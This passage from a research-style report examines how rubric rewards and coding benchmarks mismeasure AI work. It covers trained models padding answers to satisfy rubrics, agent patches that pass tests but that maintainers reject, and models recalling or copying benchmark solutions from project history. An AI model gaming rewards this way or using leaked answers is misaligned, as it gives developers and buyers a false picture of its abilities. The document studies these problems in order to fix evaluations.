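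In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested graders more directly. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything the criterion required, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0 per cent of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8 per cent. Their fix makes the grader check separately whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it. This mainly corrects grading errors, and a more careful grader will still ignore any fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

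### What the rubrics left out

The clearest sign that the rubric left something out came from the medical run with the strong grader. The panel compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 questions. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

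| Quality | Untrained model's rating | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were almost three times as long. They contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

To see what the rubrics rewarded, Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a clear style, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Those that penalise errors or other faults carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the model's success on the presence criteria rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while its success on the others slipped from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The model improved most on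 safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer. Its share of the available credit for them rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent.

The imbalance is understandable because someone writing a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but an answer can be misleading or padded in far too many ways to list.

The panel's preference for the untrained model needs some caution, because it partly reflects what Mahmoud and colleagues asked the judges to value. The judges without the rubric were still told to rate the qualities in the table, to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The judges were also all language models. Their verdicts on individual criteria agreed fairly well with those of medical and science experts, but that comparison didn't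 cover their overall preferences.

Mahmoud and colleagues did each training run only once, and their explanation is based on correlations. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer, but the experiment didn't include a rubric with more weight on faults, which would have tested the explanation directly. The main model was also small. They repeated the weak-grader run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters and again found growing grader error, but those runs provide little evidence about omissions with a strong grader.

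The result is more favourable on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, where the model trained with the strong grader improved from 0.214 to 0.316. However, 76.1 per cent of the weight in HealthBench also rewards the presence of content, so the test may share the training rubric's omissions, which weakens this evidence. Judges without a rubric rated the trained model's HealthBench answers lower overall, but only by 0.24 points. Some of the improvement was probably real, and an evaluator who cared more about completeness than brevity could reasonably prefer the trained model.

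### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the way a program adds up the criteria. An answer can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. For example, a correct decision to send someone to hospital may earn no more points than a reminder to drink water.

The paper tests this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording changed it.

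In the paper's experiments, Qwen3-4B was then trained on medical rubrics and scored on two parts of HealthBench. One part uses criteria specific to each conversation, similar in kind to the training criteria. The other uses criteria that a group of doctors agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. These criteria served as a held-out measure, although a language model applied them.

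| Training reward | Criteria specific to each conversation | Doctors' agreed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After ordinary training, the model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case. But shortening the answers hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

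Grouping helped more. A group's weight counts only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. In the blood pressure example, suppose one group contains timing, side effects and the ban on false claims, and the other contains missed doses and when to call a doctor. The short answer still scores 3/5, but the long one drops to 2/5. This result depends on how the criteria are grouped. If the ban were in the second group, both answers would score 2/5.

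In the fifth row, the grader saw the same list but gave one overall score. This did about as well as ProRubric, the paper's own method, which rewrites the groups and adds to each one a condition that makes it fail, such as delaying urgent care. These conditions supply some of what the original list omitted, but removing them lowered the score on the doctors' criteria by only 2.3 points, which is small given how much results varied between runs.

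Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that simple addition was one cause. But most of the loss remained under every method in the table, so changing the arithmetic isn't enough.

The harm also depends on the subject. When the same method trained a model for writing, its score on a comparable measure rose by 16 points, and two judges with no rubric preferred the trained model almost every time. The paper doesn't establish why writing was different, but it suggests that writing models may work added material into the text instead of tacking it on.

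### Repairs that keep the same criteria

Some repairs are meant to stop the model from relying too heavily on a fixed rubric. Yang and colleagues propose Rubric Dropout, which removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to a question are scored with the same shortened rubric, so the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time.

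Late in training, Qwen3-8B averaged 28.2 per cent on the medical test under the stronger judge without dropout, and 30.1 per cent when about half the criteria were missing at each step. In science, dropout raised the average from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent. Removing 60 per cent of the criteria lowered the medical average to 27.7 per cent, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of the skill.

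Many rubrics include nearly the same criterion twice. If each of the two is independently removed half the time, both are removed only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. It improved the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Dropout reduces overfitting to the rubric, but it doesn't supply missing criteria. If no criterion covers padding, no random selection of criteria will cover it. The best score during training hardly changed (31.2 per cent without dropout and 31.5 with it in the main medical comparison), so the benefit came mainly from a smaller decline afterwards. A developer with a good held-out measure might do nearly as well by stopping training at the peak. The stronger judge also used a rubric, so its scores can't show whether dropout improved qualities that the rubric left out.

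Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, examine a different weakness, which is that rubrics weight qualities unevenly. They sorted the criteria for chat answers into five dimensions, including factual reliability and communication style. As the total reward rose during ordinary training, the score for conciseness fell. The rubrics mentioned conciseness but gave it too little weight, relative to the other criteria, to prevent this decline.

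Their balancing method takes a group of answers, rescales their scores on each dimension to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then averages the dimensions equally. With only two answers, a win on any dimension counts the same, whatever the margin. In the blood pressure example, the long answer wins on content and the short one wins on accuracy, so they tie. If the rubric also covered conciseness, the short answer would win.

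Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and averaged its results over the last third of training. On Arena-Hard, a test of chat answers, balancing raised the average from 67.4 to 72.5, while the better version of Rubric Dropout reached 69.5. In medicine, where the weights were already more even, the two methods did about equally well. The gain from balancing depended on putting the dimensions on a common scale. Averaging the raw dimension scores lowered the result to 64.8, below ordinary training, because dimensions with widely spread scores dominated the average.

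Balancing the rubric's dimensions helps with a quality that has too little weight, but not with one the rubric leaves out, because there is no dimension for it to weight.

### Repairs that supply what is missing

Xia and colleagues also try to use people's overall preferences to recover qualities that a rubric leaves out. They use a preference model, which learns from people's choices between answers and gives each new answer a single score. People can consider the omitted qualities when they choose, so this score may contain information about them. But it also overlaps with the rubric score, so adding the two would count some qualities twice.

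The solution is to keep only the *residual*, the part of the preference score that the rubric scores don't predict. Suppose that, on average, an answer one point better on the rubric is half a point better on the preference score. An answer one point above average on the rubric should then be 0.5 above average on preference. If it is 0.3 below average instead, its residual is −0.8, and it may have a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. An answer that is average on the rubric but 0.8 above average on preference has a residual of +0.8. The method calculates the residual from all the dimensions that the question's rubric covers, puts it on the common scale, and rewards it as another dimension.

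On Arena-Hard, the late-training averages were:

| Reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Rubric only | 67.4 |
| Preference score only | 77.1 |
| Rubric plus preference score | 78.1 |
| Rubric plus residual | 79.6 |

This method addresses omission, but most of the gain came from the preference model, and removing the overlap added only about 1.5 points. Arena-Hard also compares whole answers, so it measures something close to what the preference model rewards. Xia and colleagues tested the method only on chat because they had no suitable preference model for science or medicine.

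The residual can mix good qualities that the rubric missed with bad ones that people happen to like, and the calculation can't separate them. If the people whose choices trained the preference model liked flattery, and the rubric doesn't mention it, flattery will end up in the residual and be rewarded. The residual may also lose part of an omitted quality if that quality usually accompanies something the rubric covers.

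A more direct repair is to write the missing criteria. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compares methods that include a simple version of this, which adds two general criteria to each rubric. One requires every part of the answer to be necessary, and the other requires every claim to be correct and supported. If a rubric already had 30 criteria and the two new ones had the same weight as the rest, they would make up only about 6 per cent of the total. Another method has a language model raise the weights of criteria that concern faults.

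General criteria can't cover every fault that matters for a particular question, and language models often write poor criteria. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested rubrics written by models for tasks that can't be completed as asked, where an honest answer has to respect the limits of the evidence. Other models wrote answers designed to exploit the rubrics. On 45 selected tasks, these answers succeeded at least 36 per cent of the time against every rubric-writing model tested, but never against rubrics that followed a prepared list of permitted and prohibited claims. The exact rates are uncertain, since the rate for one set of rubrics ranged from 33.3 to 75.6 per cent depending on how the researchers checked the results.

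*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method for finding such gaps before training begins. One language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion in the draft rubric. For example, if the only criterion is that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A second model confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision preserves the other valid criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds but ends early if three consecutive rounds produce no change.

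The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best competing method and 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was only 71.7 per cent when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer, so asking a model what its rubric has missed is a much weaker check.

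They then trained three small models with the rubrics, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. Some of the differences were slight. On AlpacaEval, a test of general chat answers, Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 40.0 to 42.4 per cent, compared with 42.2 for the best competing method. RubricArmor did best in every comparison that adjusted for length or style, which suggests that the improvement didn't come just from longer or more elaborately formatted answers.

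The revised rubrics were hardly longer than the originals. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, while accuracy improved considerably. RubricArmor mostly made the criteria more exact and added a few to catch demonstrable faults. Of the repairs that rely on written criteria, it has the best evidence of reducing omissions, but it can only fix faults that its models detect. If the attacking model never finds a fault, or the checking model labels it harmless, answers that contain it will still get full marks.

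## How well do benchmark scores predict useful work?

Even a score that plays no part in training can mislead people who use it to choose an agent. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers publish benchmark results when they release a model, and other companies use them to decide what to buy. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) imagines an engineering director who sees that a model scores 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and reorganises a team around it. Whether this is wise depends on how many of the successful patches the team could use.

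### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug report or request that programmers have already dealt with in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a program then runs two sets of tests on the agent's patch, neither of which the agent has seen:

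- tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, to check that the patch solves the problem
- tests that passed both before and after the human fix, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

The agent gets credit only if every test passes. OpenAI released this version of the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

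Besides readability, these tests leave out whether the patch follows the project's conventions or duplicates existing code. They also check only part of what the code does, because they cover a limited number of inputs. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a study in which 7.8 per cent of the patches that had been counted as correct failed tests written by developers, and 29.6 per cent behaved differently from the human fix. Some of those patches were clearly wrong, though different behaviour isn't always a mistake.

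### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026, the research organisation METR published a study of whether open-source maintainers, who decide which patches to merge into a project's code, would merge patches that earn credit on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches written by agents. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models released in 2024 and 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an agent had written each patch. The maintainers either accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

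The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. Reviewers evidently disagree, or their standards change, so METR expressed each agent's acceptance rate as a percentage of this human baseline.

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 74 per cent of tasks, and the maintainers accept its patches on 34 per cent. If they accept 68 per cent of human patches, the agent's adjusted acceptance rate is 34/68, or 50 per cent. Its test score stays at 74 per cent because every human patch passes the tests. The adjustment therefore shrinks the gap between the two rates from 40 percentage points to 24.

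Across the five models, METR found an average gap of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The human baseline is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 81 per cent, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. In the example, a baseline of 55 per cent would raise the adjusted acceptance rate to 62 per cent, and a baseline of 81 per cent would lower it to 42 per cent. Both adjusted rates are well below the test score.

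Minor objections didn't account for the whole gap. METR tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable. About 85 per cent of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

Some of the rejected patches were wordy or didn't follow the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't correctly fix the reported problem. The tests are supposed to catch the last two faults but missed them in these patches, and they weren't designed to measure wordiness or adherence to the project's standards.

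A higher test score didn't always mean more usable patches. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Many of the additional patches worked but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

METR also estimated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at.

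| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

Some models rank differently when they are judged by the maintainers' decisions instead of the tests. GPT-5 drops from ahead of Opus 4 to behind it, which fits METR's observation that GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Claude models. But METR had to extrapolate because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so a difference of two or three minutes in the last column may be noise. The large difference between the two columns is much better established.

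It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5, so chance could explain the difference. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

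METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a review, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. Maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks during the review, and METR asked them to ignore whether a patch came with its own tests, which favoured the agents.

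An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (August 2025), used a stricter standard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests 38 per cent of the time. Researchers at METR, who weren't maintainers of the projects, reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated average of 26 minutes of further work, on tasks that had taken people an average of 1.3 hours. Missing tests, poor documentation and bad formatting were about as common in these four as in the other 11. In this very small sample, passing the tests gave little indication of how good the rest of the work was.

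### Newer evidence about usefulness

Developers have released several generations of models since Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in METR's March study. METR does not appear to have repeated the study with any of them, so the size of the gap for current agents is unknown.

Experiments on programmers' productivity haven't filled this gap. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 per cent slower in early 2025. It began a larger experiment that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the new data unreliable. More developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. The experiment probably missed some of the people AI helps most, which would make the tools look less useful than they are.

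OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates for agents working on the company's own research. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models, so a manager who wanted help with that code would learn little from the overall rate.

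Acceptance by a maintainer is also only a proxy for useful work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 agent-written patches that maintainers had merged to improve software's performance. When the researchers measured the effect, 18 improved performance, but nine made no significant difference or made it worse. Many of the patches came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the patch worked. A maintainer can easily see that code is badly written, but may have to run it under a realistic load to find out whether it is faster.

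### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Test scores can also be too low if the tests reject acceptable patches. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and checked this on a small set of patches covering 27 issues. It found a patch that the tests had wrongly rejected for only one of those issues.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is compatible with METR's result, although the two seem to conflict. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of these tasks, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. But a test that could reject a correct patch makes no difference when the agent's patch is wrong anyway. METR's sample was also small and not random.

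In one of the tasks that OpenAI audited, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another task, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers one, but the tests check all three.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had built around longer and more varied tasks. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, people wrote a description and a list of requirements for each task, but scoring still used the same two kinds of test as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

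OpenAI then audited the new benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes how an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation. The faults were of four kinds:

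- tests that insist on details the description doesn't specify
- descriptions that leave out requirements the tests enforce
- tests that check too little, so that incomplete patches pass
- descriptions that point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of how small a fault can be. The task description asked for one space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed.

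Faults like this should have lowered scores, yet the best agent passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests explain some of these passes, but they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the first count and 69 by the second. To pass the rest, the agent must have met a requirement that the description left out or got wrong, either by guessing well or by already knowing the answer.

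Agents can sometimes recall or look up the answer to a benchmark task instead of working it out. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified, and each could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only the task's ID. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models found the solution in the project's stored history of changes and copied it. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index for this reason a few weeks before OpenAI's audit.

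Leaked answers are contamination, and so are over-strict tests, although these lower the score. A test that checks too little is an omission.

These errors can cancel out. Suppose an agent can solve 70 of 100 tasks by itself. Over-strict tests reject 15 of its correct patches, weak tests pass 5 incomplete ones, and the agent solves 10 more tasks by remembering the published fix. Its score is still 70. Repairing only the over-strict tests would raise the score to 85 and make it less accurate. Repairing every fault would bring it back to 70, but still wouldn't show how many of those 70 patches a maintainer would accept.

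Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard should have an *audit trail* reporting the results of manual checks, the hidden requirements in the tests and any precautions against leaks. Any cleaner subset of the tasks would have its own score. Outsiders can't currently calculate such a score for SWE-Bench Pro because OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task. An audit trail would help mostly with faulty tests and leaked answers. To address omissions, it would also have to list the parts of the job that the tests don't try to measure.

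### Judging the whole deliverable

The Remote Labor Index uses human evaluators instead of automatic tests. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. According to Scale AI, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. An agent produces the finished work from the client's instructions and files, and the evaluators compare it with what the professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

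Evaluators look at the whole deliverable, so they can penalise faults that nobody thought to list. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent, or 6 of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

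Scores rose partly because the models improved and partly because the agents were given more time and better tools. In the first evaluations, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. The early scores probably understated what the models could do.

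This kind of judging is expensive. The original evaluation used three judges per project, or 720 judgements for each agent. Running the agents adds to the cost. The limit for Fable 5 was $150 per project, so a full run could cost up to $36,000.

The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge to reduce its need for human evaluators. It adjusted the judge until the pass rate for four older agents was close to the human evaluators' 3.3 per cent, then used it to evaluate two newer models.

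| Model | Human evaluators | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automatic judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could help with choosing between them, but it greatly overestimated how much work they could do. One reason is that a judge has to operate professional software to inspect the files. For an interior design project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

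Human judges can't assess what the benchmark never asks an agent to do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that an agent works from one fixed set of instructions and submits its work once. It doesn't have to find out what a vague client wants, respond to feedback or take account of a company's policies. The benchmark's designers also chose projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, so it contains a lot of design and multimedia work. Brand and Burnham expect progress on the benchmark to accompany real usefulness, but they don't think a high score would mean an agent could replace a whole profession.

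A client can't tell from the automation rate which projects will succeed. At a rate of 41.3 per cent, somebody still has to check every deliverable, and the cost of using the agent includes that time.

### What benchmarks claim to measure

The three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham compared are all meant to measure economically valuable work. In February 2026, the best scores were 4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, 30 per cent on APEX-Agents (tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law) and 74 per cent on GDPval (tasks from 44 occupations). The scores could differ so much because the phrase "economically valuable work" is too broad to define a skill. Quoting only one of these figures would therefore be misleading.

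Vague definitions are common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences up to 2024.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Scored answers only by exact match | 40.7% |
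| Used human ratings for at least some answers | 13.0% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Offered evidence that they measured what they claimed to | 53.4% |

About a fifth of the benchmarks included no definition, and experts would dispute 47.8 per cent of the definitions in the rest. So only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Where experts dispute a definition, readers need to know which one the designers chose.

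Exact matching, which gives credit only if an answer is the same as the expected one, works well for arithmetic but can't score the clarity of an explanation. Most of the benchmark papers also lacked the statistics readers need to tell a real difference between agents from luck. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, for example, two equally good agents that each succeed about 70 per cent of the time could score 5 points apart by chance, if their results are independent.

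These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review covers papers from 2024 or earlier, so it leaves out newer benchmarks for agents, such as SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index.

Gorinova and colleagues, who build coding agents at the software company Tessl, argue that benchmarks for such agents are also poorly defined. A score usually appears next to a model's name, but it also depends on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and decides when to try again. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 per cent with one harness and 79.8 per cent with another. A company that chose a model by its score and then used a different harness might get much worse results.

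They also object that most tests are based on a single human solution, and that one overall score doesn't help developers find which part of an agent failed. Their evidence for a gap between benchmarks and real use is weaker than METR's. They contrast scores above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with acceptance rates of 35 to 64 per cent for agents' patches in real projects. The scores and the acceptance rates come from different agents and tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain much of the contrast. METR instead compared two verdicts on the same patches.

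Gorinova and colleagues want benchmarks to check what software does without assuming how the programmer wrote it, and to score its design against rubrics. With such checks, a good patch would no longer fail because of a function's name. Scoring design would be harder, because the rubrics could have the same gaps as the rubrics developers use in training. Bean and colleagues make the more modest recommendation that benchmark designers define the skill precisely and state which parts of it the benchmark leaves out, which any designer could do with little effort.

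## How can an omission be detected?

An evaluator can find an unnoticed omission only by comparing the score with something outside it, such as a description of the job, the results of known experts or a second test. Some of these methods are much more expensive than others, and each can miss an omission that another would catch.

### Mapping the score onto the job

The easiest method is to list the parts of the job, match each test item to the parts it covers, and look for parts with no items. The evaluator can do this without any test results.

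In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks of AI agents with a list from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities each one involves. A language model matched a sample of 10,288 tasks to the list. In a check of 90 tasks, its matches agreed with people's about 90 per cent of the time.

The tasks were overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6 per cent of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4 per cent of the matched examples and legal work for 0.3 per cent, although most work in both fields is digital.

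A useful map has to show how much weight each part gets, because showing only which parts are covered can hide some of the imbalance. Together, the tasks used 85.4 per cent of the skills on the list, but a skill counted as covered if a single task used it. Getting information and working with computers took up a disproportionate share of the tasks, while dealing with other people hardly appeared.

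Mapping is also a quick way to check an impressive result. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a score of 0.93 for the work of survey researchers, but the 13 items used to calculate it covered only one of the occupation's 11 relevant activities.

A map can still make a score look more complete than it is. Wang and colleagues based their map on each task's instructions rather than its scoring rule, and the instructions may call for maintainable code even if the tests check only outputs.

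The map doesn't show whether a gap matters either. A gap may be harmless if skill at the tested activities predicts skill at the untested ones, but *Validation of educational assessments* reports that in the health professions, performance on one task generally fails to predict performance on another. Finally, a map can't reveal a part of the skill that nobody listed. For example, a list of driving manoeuvres might leave out restraint.

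### Comparing known groups

If a score measures a skill, experts should score higher than beginners. When they don't, the score probably leaves out something that experts do well, or penalises them for it.

The best-known example comes from a common type of medical examination, the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Examiners score candidates as they move between stations, where an actor often plays a patient. Examiners can use a checklist of specific actions, such as asking about sleep, or a global rating, which is a holistic judgement.

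*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 family practice residents and 14 experienced family physicians at two psychiatry stations. The physicians got the highest global ratings and the lowest checklist scores.

The usual explanation is that experts ask fewer, better-chosen questions. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023) describes novices as collecting a lot of information without much structure, while experts respond to what the patient says and skip less important steps. Suppose a checklist has 20 questions. A student who works through 16 of them scores 80 per cent, even without understanding the answers. A physician who identifies the problem after nine questions and spends the remaining time explaining it scores 45 per cent.

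The direct evidence for this explanation is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) coded everything 14 clerks, 14 residents and 14 family physicians said in two 15-minute interviews. Questions made up 76 per cent of the clerks' utterances and 67 per cent of the family physicians'. The family physicians seemed to have a different style, but only their use of summary statements differed significantly from the other groups'. The researchers concluded that the differences were too subtle to count and classify, so a few extra checklist items might not capture them.

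A later study also casts doubt on how general the original result was. Wood and Pugh examined 27 stations from three sittings of an examination for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. At 13 stations, checklist scores and global ratings rose equally with training. Only one station fitted the pattern that Hodges and colleagues found, in which ratings rose and checklist scores didn't. The other 13 fitted neither pattern.

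These findings are compatible. Wood and Pugh's most senior candidates were still residents, so a checklist could track progress through residency and then penalise the shortcuts that doctors learn in practice. Interviewing a psychiatric patient may also depend less on a fixed set of steps than many internal medicine tasks do. But two psychiatry stations are too little evidence to show that checklists in general can't measure expertise.

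A systematic review of 45 studies that used simulations to assess health professionals supports the same conclusion. Checklist scores and global ratings had an average correlation of 0.76, and were usually related about equally strongly to other measures of skill. Half of the studies concerned surgery, where the order and completeness of steps often matter. Global ratings were more consistent from one assessment station to another, and the reviewers thought these ratings might capture finer aspects of expertise.

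The way checklist items are scored also matters. *Skill Proficiency is Predicted by Intubation Frequency of Emergency Medicine Attending Physicians* repeats the criticism that yes-or-no items give a novice who performs every step badly the same credit as an expert. In a study of 45 physicians performing heart ultrasound, a checklist separated levels of expertise, as did the global rating. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* suggests that the checklist did so because examiners scored each item from one to five. A graded scale may be unnecessary for simple skills that involve little more than carrying out the steps correctly, such as scrubbing and putting on a surgical gown and gloves. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* reports that a 22-item checklist for this skill also distinguished learners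 by experience.

A score that separates experts from novices can still leave out much of the skill. Experienced surgeons have better manual skills and better judgement than students, so a test of hand movements alone will rank the two groups correctly. Comparing experts with novices therefore reveals an omission only if it's serious enough to distort the ranking.

AI agents have no equivalent of years in practice, but an evaluator can create a known difference in quality by damaging good work. Fan and Yoon did this by deleting the required content from answers.

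### Comparing two measures of the same performance

An evaluator can score the same people in two ways and see whether the results agree, instead of comparing groups. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014) did this with 144 Dutch residents at the end of a two-week course. Each resident treated one simulated emergency. A rater used a checklist to record whether critical decisions were correct and timely, scored nine competencies, and gave an overall mark out of ten for working independently in an emergency department.

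Checklist scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with the overall mark, compared with 0.85 for competency scores. The checklist's correlation is so low partly for two reasons other than omission, so the checklist may have left out less of what the raters cared about than the figure suggests.

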